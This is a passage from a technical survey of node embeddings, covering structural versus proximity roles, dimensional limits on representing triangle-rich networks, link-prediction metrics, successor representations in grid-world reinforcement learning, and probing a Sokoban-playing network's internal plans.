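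GraphWave then ignores which node holds each amount and keeps only the distribution of the amounts. It summarises this distribution by averaging exp(itΨ(m, a)) over all m for 50 values of t, where i is the square root of −1. Applying the same step to the DeepWalk table for the two triangles would make nodes a and f identical, since their rows contain the same numbers in reverse order.

On a barbell graph with eight roles, GraphWave gave nodes with the same role identical vectors, while struc2vec gave them nearly identical ones. Donnat and colleagues, who designed GraphWave, also attached small house-shaped graphs to a ring and predicted each node's role from its four nearest neighbours in the embedding. The predictions were correct 100% of the time with GraphWave, 99% with struc2vec, 13% with DeepWalk and 8% with node2vec. After they added random edges, accuracy fell to 87% with GraphWave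 and 46% with struc2vec. Researchers usually find that their own method performs best, so the ranking of GraphWave above struc2vec may not be reliable, but the struc2vec team also found that DeepWalk and node2vec do badly.

### The dispute over node2vec

Leskovec helped design both node2vec and GraphWave. Node2vec's low score is hard to reconcile with his and Grover's earlier claim that it can capture roles. They illustrated the claim with two hubs in separate communities, which they said should have similar vectors. Their evidence was the *Les Misérables* network, in which node2vec grouped characters who link subplots. Those characters may also be near one another, so the grouping could reflect proximity.

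Rossi and colleagues argued that no setting of p and q could produce the claimed result, because random walks tend to stay inside communities. In B(10,10), a walk can leave a group only from the bridge node, where one edge in ten leads out. A five-step DeepWalk walk from a random member of the group stays inside about 95% of the time. Raising q makes the walk even more likely to stay inside, as it did in the two triangles.

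Part of the dispute is over the term "structural equivalence", which Grover and Leskovec used for their target. In sociology it means having the same neighbours, so nodes that are equivalent in this sense are at most two steps apart. *Towards Understanding and Evaluating Structural Node Embeddings* (Jin, Heimann and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes it from automorphic equivalence, where a symmetry of the graph maps one node to the other, as it does with p1 and p10. Jin, Heimann and colleagues found that proximity methods are the best at capturing structural equivalence in the sociological sense. So node2vec can capture that kind of equivalence and still separate the two hubs that Grover and Leskovec used as their example.

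*ffstruc2vec* (Heidrich, Heidemann and colleagues, 2025) revisits the question using networks of airports, where an edge means that commercial flights connect two airports. The task was to predict each airport's activity quartile, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The paper's method, also called ffstruc2vec, replaces the layers of struc2vec with a single graph and adjusts the weight of each structural measure to the task.

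| Network | DeepWalk | node2vec | Degree alone | struc2vec | ffstruc2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 53.3% | 58.9% | 81.1% | 75.9% | 82.6% |
| Europe | 48.1% | 50.8% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| United States | 62.4% | 66.2% | 58.2% | 67.1% | 69.7% |
| Average | 54.6% | 58.6% | 65.4% | 68.2% | 71.3% |

An automatic search for node2vec's settings favoured a large p and a small q. Heidrich and colleagues read this as a preference for structure, but Grover and Leskovec had associated a small q with communities. The gain over DeepWalk therefore does not support the original claim. Counting an airport's connections also worked better than node2vec on average. The exception was the American network, where even DeepWalk beat the count, so an American airport's location is probably related to how busy it is.

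### One embedding as a sample

Srinivasan and Ribeiro (2019), in *On the Equivalence between Positional Node Embeddings and Structural Graph Representations*, argue that positional and structural embeddings are more closely related than they look. (This is a different Ribeiro.) They treat a positional embedding, such as one from DeepWalk or an SVD, as a random sample, because its coordinates depend on the starting values or the order of the nodes. A structural representation corresponds to the distribution of possible samples. Nodes with the same role have the same distribution, even if they are far apart in every sample.

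The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so one run on the barbell graph may put p1 at 0.81 and p10 at −0.81, and another may do the reverse. Over many runs, the squared coordinate averages about 0.65 for both nodes and 0.40 for p2, which recovers their roles. The product of two nodes' coordinates is 0.51 for p1 and p2 and −0.51 for p10 and p2 in every run, so averaging also preserves proximity, but as a property of pairs of nodes.

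Srinivasan and Ribeiro proved that, in general, any prediction that can be made from positional embeddings can also be made from structural representations, and vice versa, provided that predictions about pairs use representations of pairs. They illustrated the theorem with two disconnected food webs of the same shape. The lynx is the top predator in one, a northern forest, and the orca has the same role in the other, in the Antarctic. As they averaged up to 200 SVD embeddings, the distance between the mean vectors for the lynx and the orca shrank towards zero. However, the lynx's average distance to the coyote, which lives in the same forest, remained different from the orca's.

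Rossi and colleagues rejected this as a resolution, arguing that its definitions differ from those in the rest of the literature. The theorem is not in doubt, but it is little help to someone who trains one embedding and lists the nearest neighbours, because that person has a single sample, in which p1 and p10 are on opposite sides.

### Three properties that cannot hold together

A more general conflict appears in work by Roddenberry, Zhu and Segarra (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Node Embedding*. They start from a network with a dissimilarity between every two nodes and treat an embedding as a rule that assigns new distances. Leaving aside any extra data attached to the nodes, they ask for three properties:

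- **Self-containedness:** in a network of two nodes, the new distance depends only on the original dissimilarity.
- **Consistency:** if one network can be mapped into another without increasing any dissimilarity, no new distance increases either.
- **Graph-awareness:** for any two nodes in a larger network, it is possible to change their new distance by increasing dissimilarities elsewhere, while their own stays fixed.

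No embedding has graph-awareness, consistency and self-containedness together. If one did, then in a network of three nodes i, j and k, each at dissimilarity 1 from the others, some increase in the dissimilarities to k would change the new distance between i and j. A second network contains only i and j, still at dissimilarity 1. Mapping this network into the larger one increases no dissimilarity, so by consistency the new distance between i and j is no greater in the larger network. Merging k into j maps the larger network onto the smaller one, again without an increase, so the distance is no smaller either. The two distances are therefore equal, both before and after the dissimilarities to k increase. Self-containedness fixes the two-node distance, so the increase cannot change the new distance between i and j, which contradicts graph-awareness.

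There are two ways to avoid this result. The first is to keep consistency and weaken graph-awareness, so that dissimilarities elsewhere may fall as well as rise. Single-linkage clustering then satisfies all three conditions. It defines the distance between two nodes as the largest jump on the path between them, choosing the path that makes this jump as small as possible. The second is to weaken consistency by excluding maps that merge nodes. This blocks the second half of the proof and leaves graph-awareness unchanged.

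Roddenberry and colleagues present the result as a conflict between local and global structure. The result does not prove that proximity and role are incompatible, because none of the three properties requires mirror-image nodes to be close in the embedding. One of their examples gives each node a single coordinate, taken from the leading eigenvector of a matrix of connection strengths. The eigenvector's entries are all positive, so in a barbell graph it must be symmetric, and p1 and p10 get the same coordinate. This embedding is self-contained and graph-aware but not consistent.

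### Wiring and what passes along it

GraphWave and struc2vec both start from a graph's edges alone. Suppose the nodes of a barbell graph pass messages, and p1 forwards each one unchanged while p10 garbles it. The wiring is still symmetric, so GraphWave would give the two nodes the same vector even though they do different work. Papers on role embeddings still often treat role as a guide to function. Donnat and colleagues, who developed GraphWave, expect nodes with similar roles to do similar work, for example, like managers in a company or enzymes in a cell.

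Nodes with different roles can also have the same effect. Removing any path node or either bridge stops messages between the two groups, and these 12 nodes have six different roles.

The airport networks give a rough idea of how much the wiring leaves out. Their edges show which airports have flights between them but not how many, and the best method placed between 62% and 83% of airports in the correct quartile for activity. Activity is only an amount of traffic, which is simpler to predict than what a node does with its input. Even the lynx and the orca would fail the stricter test of replacement, because an orca could not hunt hares.

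## Social networks: what a few dimensions can and cannot hold

Most people in a social network know only a tiny fraction of the others, yet two friends of the same person often know each other, so the network is sparse but full of triangles. In DBLP, a database of computer science papers, 317,000 authors average about six co-authors each. If the links were random, two co-authors of the same person would have written together about once in 50,000 cases. In the real network, an average of 63% of an author's co-author pairs have written together, partly because every paper with three authors creates a triangle. Node embeddings typically have about 100 dimensions, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough to represent so many triangles.

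### The impossibility theorem

Seshadhri, Stolman and colleagues (2020), in *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks*, give each node i a single vector vᵢ and join nodes i and j with probability

max(0, min(vᵢ · vⱼ, 1)).

This is a truncated dot product: anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. Suppose a network of n nodes generated this way has, on average, at least Δn triangles whose members all have an expected degree of at most c. The theorem then requires the vectors to have at least

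min(1, Δ⁴/c⁹) · n/log² n

dimensions, up to a constant factor. If c and Δ stay fixed while the network grows, the required number of dimensions (the rank) grows almost in proportion to n.

For example, suppose 300 people form 100 separate triangles, and the model has to reproduce them exactly. The vectors for two people in the same triangle must have a dot product of at least 1. For two people in different triangles, the dot product must be 0 or less, so their vectors must be at least 90 degrees apart. In a plane, at most four directions can be that far apart, such as north, east, south and west. In d dimensions, at most 2d can. The 100 triangles therefore need 50 dimensions, and 200 triangles would need 100.

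The general proof is easiest to follow if all vectors have the same length L and no dot product is negative:

1. Triangles require long vectors. No dot product exceeds L², so two neighbours of the same node share an edge with probability at most L². A node has at most about c² pairs of neighbours, which limits the network to L²c²n triangles. Since it has at least Δn, L² must be at least Δ/c².
2. Low degrees require small dot products. A node's edge probabilities add up to its expected degree, which is at most c, so its vector must be nearly perpendicular to almost all the others.
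3. Many long, nearly perpendicular vectors require many dimensions. If M is the table of all dot products, its rank is at least (Σ Mᵢᵢ)² / Σ Mᵢⱼ². The diagonal entries are the squared lengths, which step 1 makes large, while step 2 keeps the other entries small. The rank is therefore at least nΔ²/(c(Δ² + c⁴)), which is proportional to n.

The inequality in step 3 holds because the diagonal of M sums to the sum of its eigenvalues, the squared entries sum to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and the rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. When the vectors vary in length, a few extremely long ones could invalidate the argument. Seshadhri and colleagues show that there cannot be many of them, because in a low-dimensional space some would point in similar directions and give their nodes too many edges.

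The theorem describes how the required number of dimensions grows with network size, and it is little use for any particular network. With c = 10 and Δ = 1, the factor Δ⁴/c⁹ is one billionth, so the formula gives a minimum of less than one dimension for any real network. The practical evidence comes from experiments in which Seshadhri and colleagues made 100-dimensional SVD embeddings of four networks and generated new graphs from them. The new graphs had about the right degrees and the right total number of triangles, but 100 to 1,000 times too few triangles among low-degree nodes. For a Facebook network of 4,039 people, even 2,000 dimensions were not enough. Node2vec vectors and other formulas for edge probability also failed, although the theorem does not cover them.

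### A second vector for each node

In *Node Embeddings and Exact Low-Rank Representations of Complex Networks* (2020), Chanpuriya, Tsourakakis and colleagues replied that the result depends on giving each node only one vector. They kept the truncated dot product but, like DeepWalk, gave each node two vectors, x and y, and computed the edge between i and j from xᵢ · yⱼ.

Their construction handles the 100 triangles easily. Place the triangles along a line at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and let t be the position of a node's triangle. Then set

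xᵢ = (2 − tᵢ², 2tᵢ, −1) and yⱼ = (1, tⱼ, tⱼ²), so that xᵢ · yⱼ = 2 − (tᵢ − tⱼ)².

Two nodes in the same triangle get a value of 2, which truncation lowers to 1, while nodes in different triangles get −7 or less, which truncation raises to 0. Three dimensions are enough for any number of triangles.

The impossibility proof fails when each node has two vectors, because M can then have large negative entries. With one vector per node, the entries of M add up to the squared length of the sum of all the vectors, which can't be negative. The negative entries therefore can't outweigh the positive ones, which low degrees keep small. (Such a table is called positive semidefinite.) With two vectors per node, this limit disappears, so the negative entries can make the denominator in step 3 huge, and the inequality no longer forces the rank to be high.

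Chanpuriya and colleagues also proved that any network with maximum degree c has an exact representation in 2c + 1 dimensions, using a theorem that Alon, Frankl and Rödl published in 1985. To see why, number the nodes from 1 to n and let yⱼ contain the powers of j, from j⁰ to j²ᶜ. Let xᵢ contain the coefficients of the polynomial

1 − 2 Π (t − k)²,

where the product runs over the numbers k of i's neighbours. At each neighbour's number the polynomial equals 1, and at every other whole number it is −1 or less, so truncation gives exactly the right edges.

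However, the powers quickly become enormous, and a small relative error in them would change the graph. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) studies the same trade-off in search engines, for tables in which every set of k items is the right answer to some query. The minimum number of dimensions rises with the margin required between right and wrong answers.

For real networks, Chanpuriya and colleagues found the vectors by numerical fitting, using a smooth logistic curve in place of truncation. They then checked the result with truncation. All 11 networks they tried had exact representations, in 16 to 128 dimensions. The Facebook network needed 32 dimensions, whereas 2,000 had not been enough with one vector per node. Random networks with the same expected degrees as the Facebook network needed 96, so the fit depended on more than the degrees.

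In *How Low Can You Go?*, Nakis, Holm and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of dimensions further. They also gave each node two vectors, but drew an edge when xᵢ and yⱼ were within a fixed distance of each other.

| Network | Nodes | Dot product, 2020 | Dot product, 2025 | Distance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (machine learning papers) | 2,708 | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| ca-HepPh (physics co-authors) | about 12,000 | 32 | 19 | 16 |
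| Pubmed (diabetes papers) | about 20,000 | 48 | 17 | 14 |

Most of the improvement came from a better search, since the 2020 study had tried only dimensions that were multiples of 16. Nakis and colleagues proved that switching from dot products to distances can reduce the number of dimensions needed by at most two. They also represented an Amazon network of 335,000 products exactly in 13 dimensions.

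These results are about capacity. Chanpuriya and colleagues point out that an exact embedding may overfit, and their exact embeddings did poorly at classifying nodes.

### Finding communities

*Classic Graph Structural Features Outperform Factorization-Based Graph Embedding Methods on Community Labeling* (Stolman, Levy and colleagues, 2022) tested how well embeddings used in practice can tell whether two nodes belong to the same community. The communities were product categories in the Amazon network and publication venues in DBLP. A third, artificial network had 100,000 nodes in communities of 20.

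Each embedding had 128 dimensions. For each node in a sample, Stolman and colleagues took the ten other nodes with the highest dot products and counted how many shared a community with it. They compared this method with a logistic regression on four simple features of each pair: the cosine between the two nodes' lists of neighbours, the number of edges between their neighbourhoods, and two personalised PageRank scores, one for each direction. These scores measure how often a random walk that keeps restarting at one node visits the other.

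| Method | Amazon | DBLP | Artificial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four structural features | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| node2vec | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| NetMF | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| DeepWalk | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the rival method had access to the whole graph and was trained on labelled pairs. Stolman and colleagues therefore also used labelled pairs to train a readout that weighted each coordinate separately. This readout lowered most scores but raised NetMF's from 0.66 to 0.76 on the artificial network and from 0.28 to 0.37 on DBLP. Neither readout used the context vectors, so another approach may have recovered some of the missing communities.

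Stolman and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. If an embedding uses one d-dimensional vector per node and approximates a table of similarities directly by VᵀV, and each row of the table adds up to at most 1, then at most d/(2ε²) pairs can have a similarity of ε or more. With 128 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is 6,400 pairs, far too few for 335,000 products. This limit doesn't apply to methods that use softmax, such as DeepWalk, which could in principle represent many small communities in about log n dimensions. But Stolman and colleagues proved that small random changes to the vectors' lengths would destroy such communities. It is unclear how small these changes can be in practice, because the threshold falls only as 1/log n and includes an unspecified constant.

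Embeddings do much better with large communities. Kojaku, Radicchi and colleagues (2023), in *Network community detection via neural embeddings*, showed that node2vec can separate communities in artificial networks right down to the limit beyond which no method could detect them. In *Convergence Guarantees for the DeepWalk Embedding on Block Models* (2024), DeepWalk needed only one dimension to separate three communities in a network of 600 nodes. A few leading eigenvectors can capture a large-scale pattern such as three large groups, but the artificial network in the labelling study had 5,000 small ones. When Chanpuriya, Musco and colleagues (2021) reconstructed graphs from DeepWalk-style embeddings in *DeepWalking Backwards*, the reconstructions often lost individual edges and the density of triangles, but kept the communities or even sharpened them.

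### Measuring link prediction

Embeddings earned much of their reputation by predicting missing links. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a real link gets a higher score than a random unlinked pair. Menand and Seshadhri (2024), in *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings*, argue that the AUC is misleading for sparse networks. Their network of 10,000 bloggers has about 50 million possible pairs, and they hid about 67,000 links. If 1% of the unlinked pairs outscored every hidden link, the AUC would still be 0.99, but about 500,000 unlinked pairs would rank above the first hidden link.

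A proposed alternative to AUC uses each node's ten best predictions. The score is the number of hidden links among them, divided by the smaller of ten and the node's total number of hidden links. On the blogger network, the embedding method Walklets had an AUC of 0.94 but scored only 0.12 on the new measure. The corresponding figures were 0.85 and 0.09 for NetMF, and 0.69 and 0.03 for DeepWalk. Counting common neighbours, which uses no embedding, also had an AUC of 0.94 but scored only 0.25, so low dimension cannot be the only reason for low scores.

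Sometimes a low score is close to the best possible. Menand and Seshadhri also tested an artificial network with blocks of 50 nodes, where any two nodes in a block had a 30% chance of being linked. After the split, a typical node had about 12 known links within its block and 3 hidden links among the 37 remaining members. The hidden links were random, so even someone who knew the blocks perfectly would find only about 27% of them in ten guesses per node. DeepWalk scored 0.24 and NetMF 0.26. The predictions were poor, as Menand and Seshadhri say, but these embeddings had captured nearly all the structure that could be learned.

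The standard test has another flaw, which made some embeddings look worse than they were. Randomly chosen links are more likely to involve popular nodes than randomly chosen unlinked pairs are. In *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that multiplying two nodes' degrees gave an average AUC of 0.83 across 90 networks, ranking 13th among 26 methods. When they chose unlinked pairs with the same bias towards popular nodes, the degree method's AUC fell to 0.54 and it ranked last, while node2vec rose from 17th to 5th and DeepWalk from 21st to 7th. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026) cites two later studies that also trace the bias to the test itself.

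### Whether the structure is "in" the vectors

In the line of triangles, the y vectors alone contain the whole graph, because each x is a fixed linear transformation of the same node's y. A readout that applies this transformation to one node's y before taking the dot product with another's recovers every edge. Cosine similarity between the y vectors does not. The triangles at positions 6 and 9 have the vectors (1, 6, 36) and (1, 9, 81), and the cosine between them is 0.998. A researcher who treated a cosine above 0.9 as a link would wrongly join these two triangles, and many others.

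Attention heads in transformers are readouts of this kind. A head multiplies one token's vector by one matrix and another token's vector by a second matrix, then takes the dot product of the results. It can therefore easily pick up a relation between two tokens that the cosine similarity of their residual-stream vectors does not show. So the absence of a pattern in cosine similarity is not evidence that the vectors lack the information.

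*Exact Representation of Sparse Networks with Symmetric Nonnegative Embeddings* (2021) shows how to convert each node's two vectors into one longer vector, provided that the readout adds the products of some coordinates and subtracts those of others. The number of dimensions needed also depends on the task. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) distinguishes ranking the right items first for each query from separating right and wrong items with one threshold for all queries. Ranking items never needs more dimensions than separating them this way, since a threshold that works for every query also puts the right items first.

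Sometimes an embedding loses information about the network that no readout can recover. Chuang and Chaintreau (2025), in *Information Loss and Disparate Effects in Network Embeddings*, studied embeddings with one vector per node, trained on dot products, in the limit of very large networks with two communities. They found that very different networks can get identical embeddings, however many dimensions are available. In one of their examples, the larger community has about two-thirds of the nodes. By their formula, a network with 40% of the possible links inside the larger community, 10% inside the smaller and none between them gets the same embedding as one with 62%, 67% and 36%, respectively.

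A flexible readout has the opposite risk, because the readout itself may supply the structure. In the construction for networks of bounded degree, the y vectors contain only powers of the numbers arbitrarily assigned to the nodes, so they are the same for every network of that size and maximum degree. All the information about who knows whom is in the x vectors. If a researcher fitted those x vectors as probes on the y vectors, the probes would reproduce any such network perfectly, including one unrelated to the data.

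## Agents in grid worlds: states embedded by how they lead to one another

An agent in a maze moves around a graph. The nodes are its possible states, such as the cells it can stand in, and an edge joins two states if one action can take the agent from one to the other. Let P(s, s′) be the probability that the agent moves from s to s′ in one step under its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. If the agent picks a random open direction at each step, P is the random-walk matrix in the DeepWalk formula.

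In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, researchers were turning such graphs into vectors long before DeepWalk. The successor representation (SR), which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, describes each state by how often the agent can expect to visit every state from there. A visit t steps in the future counts as γᵗ, where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later visits count less. Since Pᵗ contains the probabilities for t steps, the table of expected visits is

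Ψ = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹.

The identity matrix I counts the agent's presence in its starting state. Each row of Ψ is the vector for one state. Multiplying Ψ by a list r of the rewards in each state gives v = Ψr, which lists each state's value, the total discounted reward the agent can expect when it starts there. If the rewards change but the policy stays the same, only this multiplication has to be repeated.

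### A corridor and a cliff

Suppose six cells form two rows, with A, B and C on top and F, E and D below them. A wall separates the rows except on the right, where C opens onto D, so the cells form a U-shaped corridor from A to F. The agent can step into an open neighbouring cell or stand still. For a random policy that always moves, with γ = 0.9, the expected discounted visits are:

| Start | A | B | C | D | E | F |
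|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.34 | 2.97 | 1.93 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.96 | 2.14 | 2.84 | 1.93 | 1.46 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.66 | 1.46 | 1.93 | 2.84 | 2.14 | 0.96 |
| F | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.93 | 2.97 | 2.34 |

Cells A and F touch on the map, but the agent needs five steps to get from one to the other. The cosine between their rows is 0.63, compared with 0.98 for A and B. Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021) use a similar wall in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* to show why straight-line distance is a poor guide to how quickly an agent can get somewhere.

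Now suppose that D runs along a cliff edge and every step there loses the agent 100 points, while the other cells have no penalty. The rows for C and D have a cosine of 0.93, because an agent starting in either cell will soon visit much the same places. Their values under the random policy are much less alike, at −193 points for C and −284 for D, because an agent starting in D is expected to visit D about 0.9 more times. An optimal agent would stay in C, for a value of 0, and leave D immediately, for a value of −100. The SR cannot reflect these differences in value and best action because it leaves out rewards.

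### A close relative of DeepWalk

If v is an eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ, each further step multiplies it by λ again, so

Ψv = (1 + γλ + γ²λ² + …) v = v/(1 − γλ).

The SR therefore has the same eigenvectors as the random walk. In the corridor, the smoothest eigenvector after the constant one gives cells A to F the values 1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81 and −1, which puts A and F at opposite ends, like the end houses in the street.

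Sridhar Mahadevan proposed using the smoothest eigenvectors of a normalised graph Laplacian, which he called proto-value functions, as building blocks for values. In *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation*, Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017) prove that the SR's eigenvectors become these functions when each state's entry is multiplied by the square root of the state's degree and a constant. The proof assumes a uniformly random policy and an undirected graph, in which the agent can reverse every move.

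As γ approaches 1, the SR gives each pattern a weight of 1/(1 − λ), exactly 1 more than its weight in DeepWalk's table in the limit of very long windows. The methods still differ, since DeepWalk corrects for the popularity of the destination and takes logarithms. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) also identifies the SR with personalised PageRank. Restarting with probability 1 − γ at each step makes distant visits rarer in the same proportion as the discount reduces their weight.

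### Similarity depends on the policy

Two states can become more or less similar without any change to the maze. The table shows the cosines in the corridor under three policies, all with γ = 0.9:

| Policy | A and F | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Move at random | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Walk to F and stay there | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Walk to the nearer end and stay there | 0 | 0 |

In a corridor of six cells, A to F, all the cells have similar futures if the agent always ends up in F. If it goes to the nearer end instead, an agent starting in C never visits D, and the futures of these two neighbours share no cells. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) accordingly describes the successor representation (SR) as a kind of distance in time for a fixed policy.

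An embedding made from random walks on a maze's floor plan describes how a random walker would move through the maze, but training is supposed to stop the agent from walking at random. A mismatch between this embedding and the agent's internal vectors could mean that the vectors do not represent the maze, or that they represent it as the trained agent travels through it.

### Giving agents node embeddings

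Around 2020, two groups computed node embeddings from mazes and gave them to learning agents. Madjiheurem and Toni (2019), in *Representation Learning on Graphs*, used two mazes of 100 cells each, including walls. One had two rooms, and the other had a patch of obstacles that the agent entered on only 20% of attempts. The agent earned 100 points for reaching a goal. They recorded 100 random walks, built a graph by joining consecutive states, and embedded its nodes with node2vec, struc2vec, GraphWave or a variational graph autoencoder. The autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a graph and reconstructs it. The agent then estimated values as weighted sums of the embedding coordinates.

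The autoencoder did well with as few as 20 dimensions and node2vec with 30. Proto-value functions needed at least 70 for comparable performance in the two-room maze and 50 in the other maze. GraphWave failed at every size. It gave the corner cells of the two-room maze identical vectors, so no readout could assign them different values. The corners have the same structural role, but the agent needed information about each one's distance from the goal.

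Node2vec worked best with p = 1 and q = 4. Madjiheurem and Toni took this as a sign that structural equivalence matters more than community. But a high q keeps walks near their starting point, as it did in the two triangles, so the gain may have come from capturing each cell's surroundings in more detail.

Proto-value functions work best when values vary smoothly over the graph. Madjiheurem and Toni measured smoothness with the Laplacian's weighted sum of squared differences, which is small when strongly connected states have similar values. In a maze with hard-to-enter cells, the sum was 5,706 on a graph weighted by the true chances of movement and 14,832 on the graph built from samples. Part of the increase is automatic, because the second graph gives every edge a weight of 1, including edges that should have had 0.2. This weighting is also a problem in practice, because an agent that records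 only which states follow one another treats a hard-to-enter cell as a full neighbour. Proto-value functions from the sampled graph also reproduced the true values less accurately.

In *Graph-based State Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Waradpande, Kudenko and Khosla (2020) gave the vectors to a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. They used five 20-by-20 grid mazes, with small penalties for moving and larger ones for hitting obstacles. In the three mazes where the agent could move both ways, DeepWalk did best or tied for best, and GraphSAGE, which averages information from neighbouring nodes, did worst of the embeddings. In a maze with 15% of the moves removed at random, two methods designed for directed graphs beat DeepWalk.

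Every embedding beat the usual input, a matrix showing the whole grid. But as Waradpande and colleagues describe it, this matrix marked both the agent and the target with 0.75, so it may have been a weak baseline. They chose GraphSAGE partly to test a method that gives neighbouring states similar embeddings, and they warned that adjacent states need not have similar values.

Both studies show that proximity is useful to an agent that has to navigate, but the researchers supplied the vectors, so neither study shows that trained agents develop such vectors themselves. The agent also learned a readout, which could give neighbouring states different values as long as their vectors were not identical.

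### Adding rewards to the geometry

More recent methods no longer need the whole graph. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) uses one that learns the Laplacian's eigenvectors from sampled moves, which avoids a calculation whose cost grows with the cube of the number of states. There is also more theory about when the eigenvectors are enough. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that with the k smoothest patterns, the error in the values is at most

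(size of the variation in rewards)/√(λ₂ · λₖ₊₁),

plus a term for errors in learning the patterns. Here the λs are eigenvalues of the Laplacian in increasing order. λ₂ is small when a narrow passage connects two parts of the maze, so the guarantee is weakest there. The result holds for any fixed policy that can reach every state, even if moves are not reversible.

A similar bound in *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) depends on how smoothly the rewards vary over the graph. A single cell with a 100-point penalty among cells with no penalty is about as far from smooth as rewards can be. Both bounds are upper limits on the error, so the actual error may be much smaller, but neither justifies inferring two states' values from their closeness alone.

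A different solution is to put rewards into the representation. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the default representation (DR), which Piray and Daw had introduced in neuroscience. An entry of the SR adds up all paths from s to s′, each weighted by its probability times γ to the power of its length. The DR replaces this power with

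exp(total reward along the path/c),

where c is a positive constant. If every step costs the same, the SR and DR have the same eigenvectors. They differ when some cells are worse than others. In the mazes that Tse and colleagues used, an ordinary step cost 1 point and a step onto a bad tile cost 20, so crossing one bad tile reduced a path's weight as much as 20 ordinary steps. In the corridor, a costly enough cliff edge at D would separate C from E almost like a wall.

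The shortest route in these mazes crossed the bad tiles. When Tse and colleagues gave agents a bonus for following the SR's main eigenvector, the agents were led along this route. The DR's eigenvector led them around the tiles instead. A follow-up paper, *DROGO* (Tse and Machado, 2026), trained neural networks to produce the DR's eigenvector directly. In a four-room maze, agents that used this eigenvector visited bad tiles 5 to 7 times during training, compared with 130 times for agents that used the SR. Visits were also much lower in a second maze, but there was no clear difference in two others.

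In return, the DR is less flexible, because it can adapt directly to new rewards only at terminal states, where an episode ends, while the SR can adapt to new rewards anywhere. *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Esterhuysen and Jonsson, 2026) reduces each state's vector to one number per terminal state, which reflects the chance of ending there and the rewards along the way. In a maze with two terminal states, a goal and a fall, each cell would get two numbers.

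### Changing a Sokoban player's plan

Finding out what an agent's own vectors do requires changing them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, using a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Each of the network's three layers has a vector of 32 numbers for every square. The network has no built-in model of how the game works.

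Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts, the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each takes one of five values: up, down, left, right or never. Linear probes read both concepts from a square's vector far better than probes given only the board. Adding the vectors of the eight surrounding squares barely helped, so the network stores the information about each square in that square's vector.

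For the intervention, they designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At each step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent took its first step along it. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route, so disrupting its play was not enough. They tested 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route, and compared the results with those for random vectors of similar size.

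| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely between sets, so the 56.2% success rate for boxes in the first layer is fairly weak evidence. The results for the agent's route are strong in every layer. The probe vectors changed the agent's behaviour in the predicted direction, while none of the maze embeddings were tested for an effect on behaviour.

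These vectors also organise the board differently from the SR. The same "never" vector works on any square, so squares in opposite corners can share this component if the agent plans to avoid both. If the agent's route includes only one of two adjacent squares, their components can differ, as with the safe cell and the cliff edge. Bush and colleagues did not swap vectors between squares to test whether vectors that are close together have similar effects.

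## Linear networks: the same function with different internal similarities

Bush and colleagues changed the vectors of a single trained Sokoban player. With a simpler network, one can work out every set of internal vectors that computes a given function. A two-layer linear network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden vector h = W₁x, then multiplies h by a second matrix W₂, the readout, to get the output W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but it would have no hidden vectors to study.

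### The same outputs from different hidden vectors

For any invertible matrix G, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the network's output unchanged, because W₂G⁻¹GW₁x = W₂W₁x for every input x. But the dot products between hidden vectors depend on W₁ᵀW₁, which becomes W₁ᵀGᵀGW₁. These two matrices are guaranteed to be equal only if GᵀG is the identity matrix, in which case G is a rotation or a reflection.

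Suppose two inputs have the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the readout outputs them unchanged. If G has the columns (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.436), multiplying the hidden vectors by G turns them into those columns. The new readout has the rows (1, −2.06) and (0, 2.29). For the second input, it computes 0.9 − 2.06 × 0.436 ≈ 0 and 2.29 × 0.436 ≈ 1, so the output is still (0, 1).

| | Original network | After applying G |
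|---|---|---|
| Cosine between hidden vectors | 0 | 0.9 |
| Distance between hidden vectors | 1.41 | 0.45 |
| Distance between outputs | 1.41 | 1.41 |
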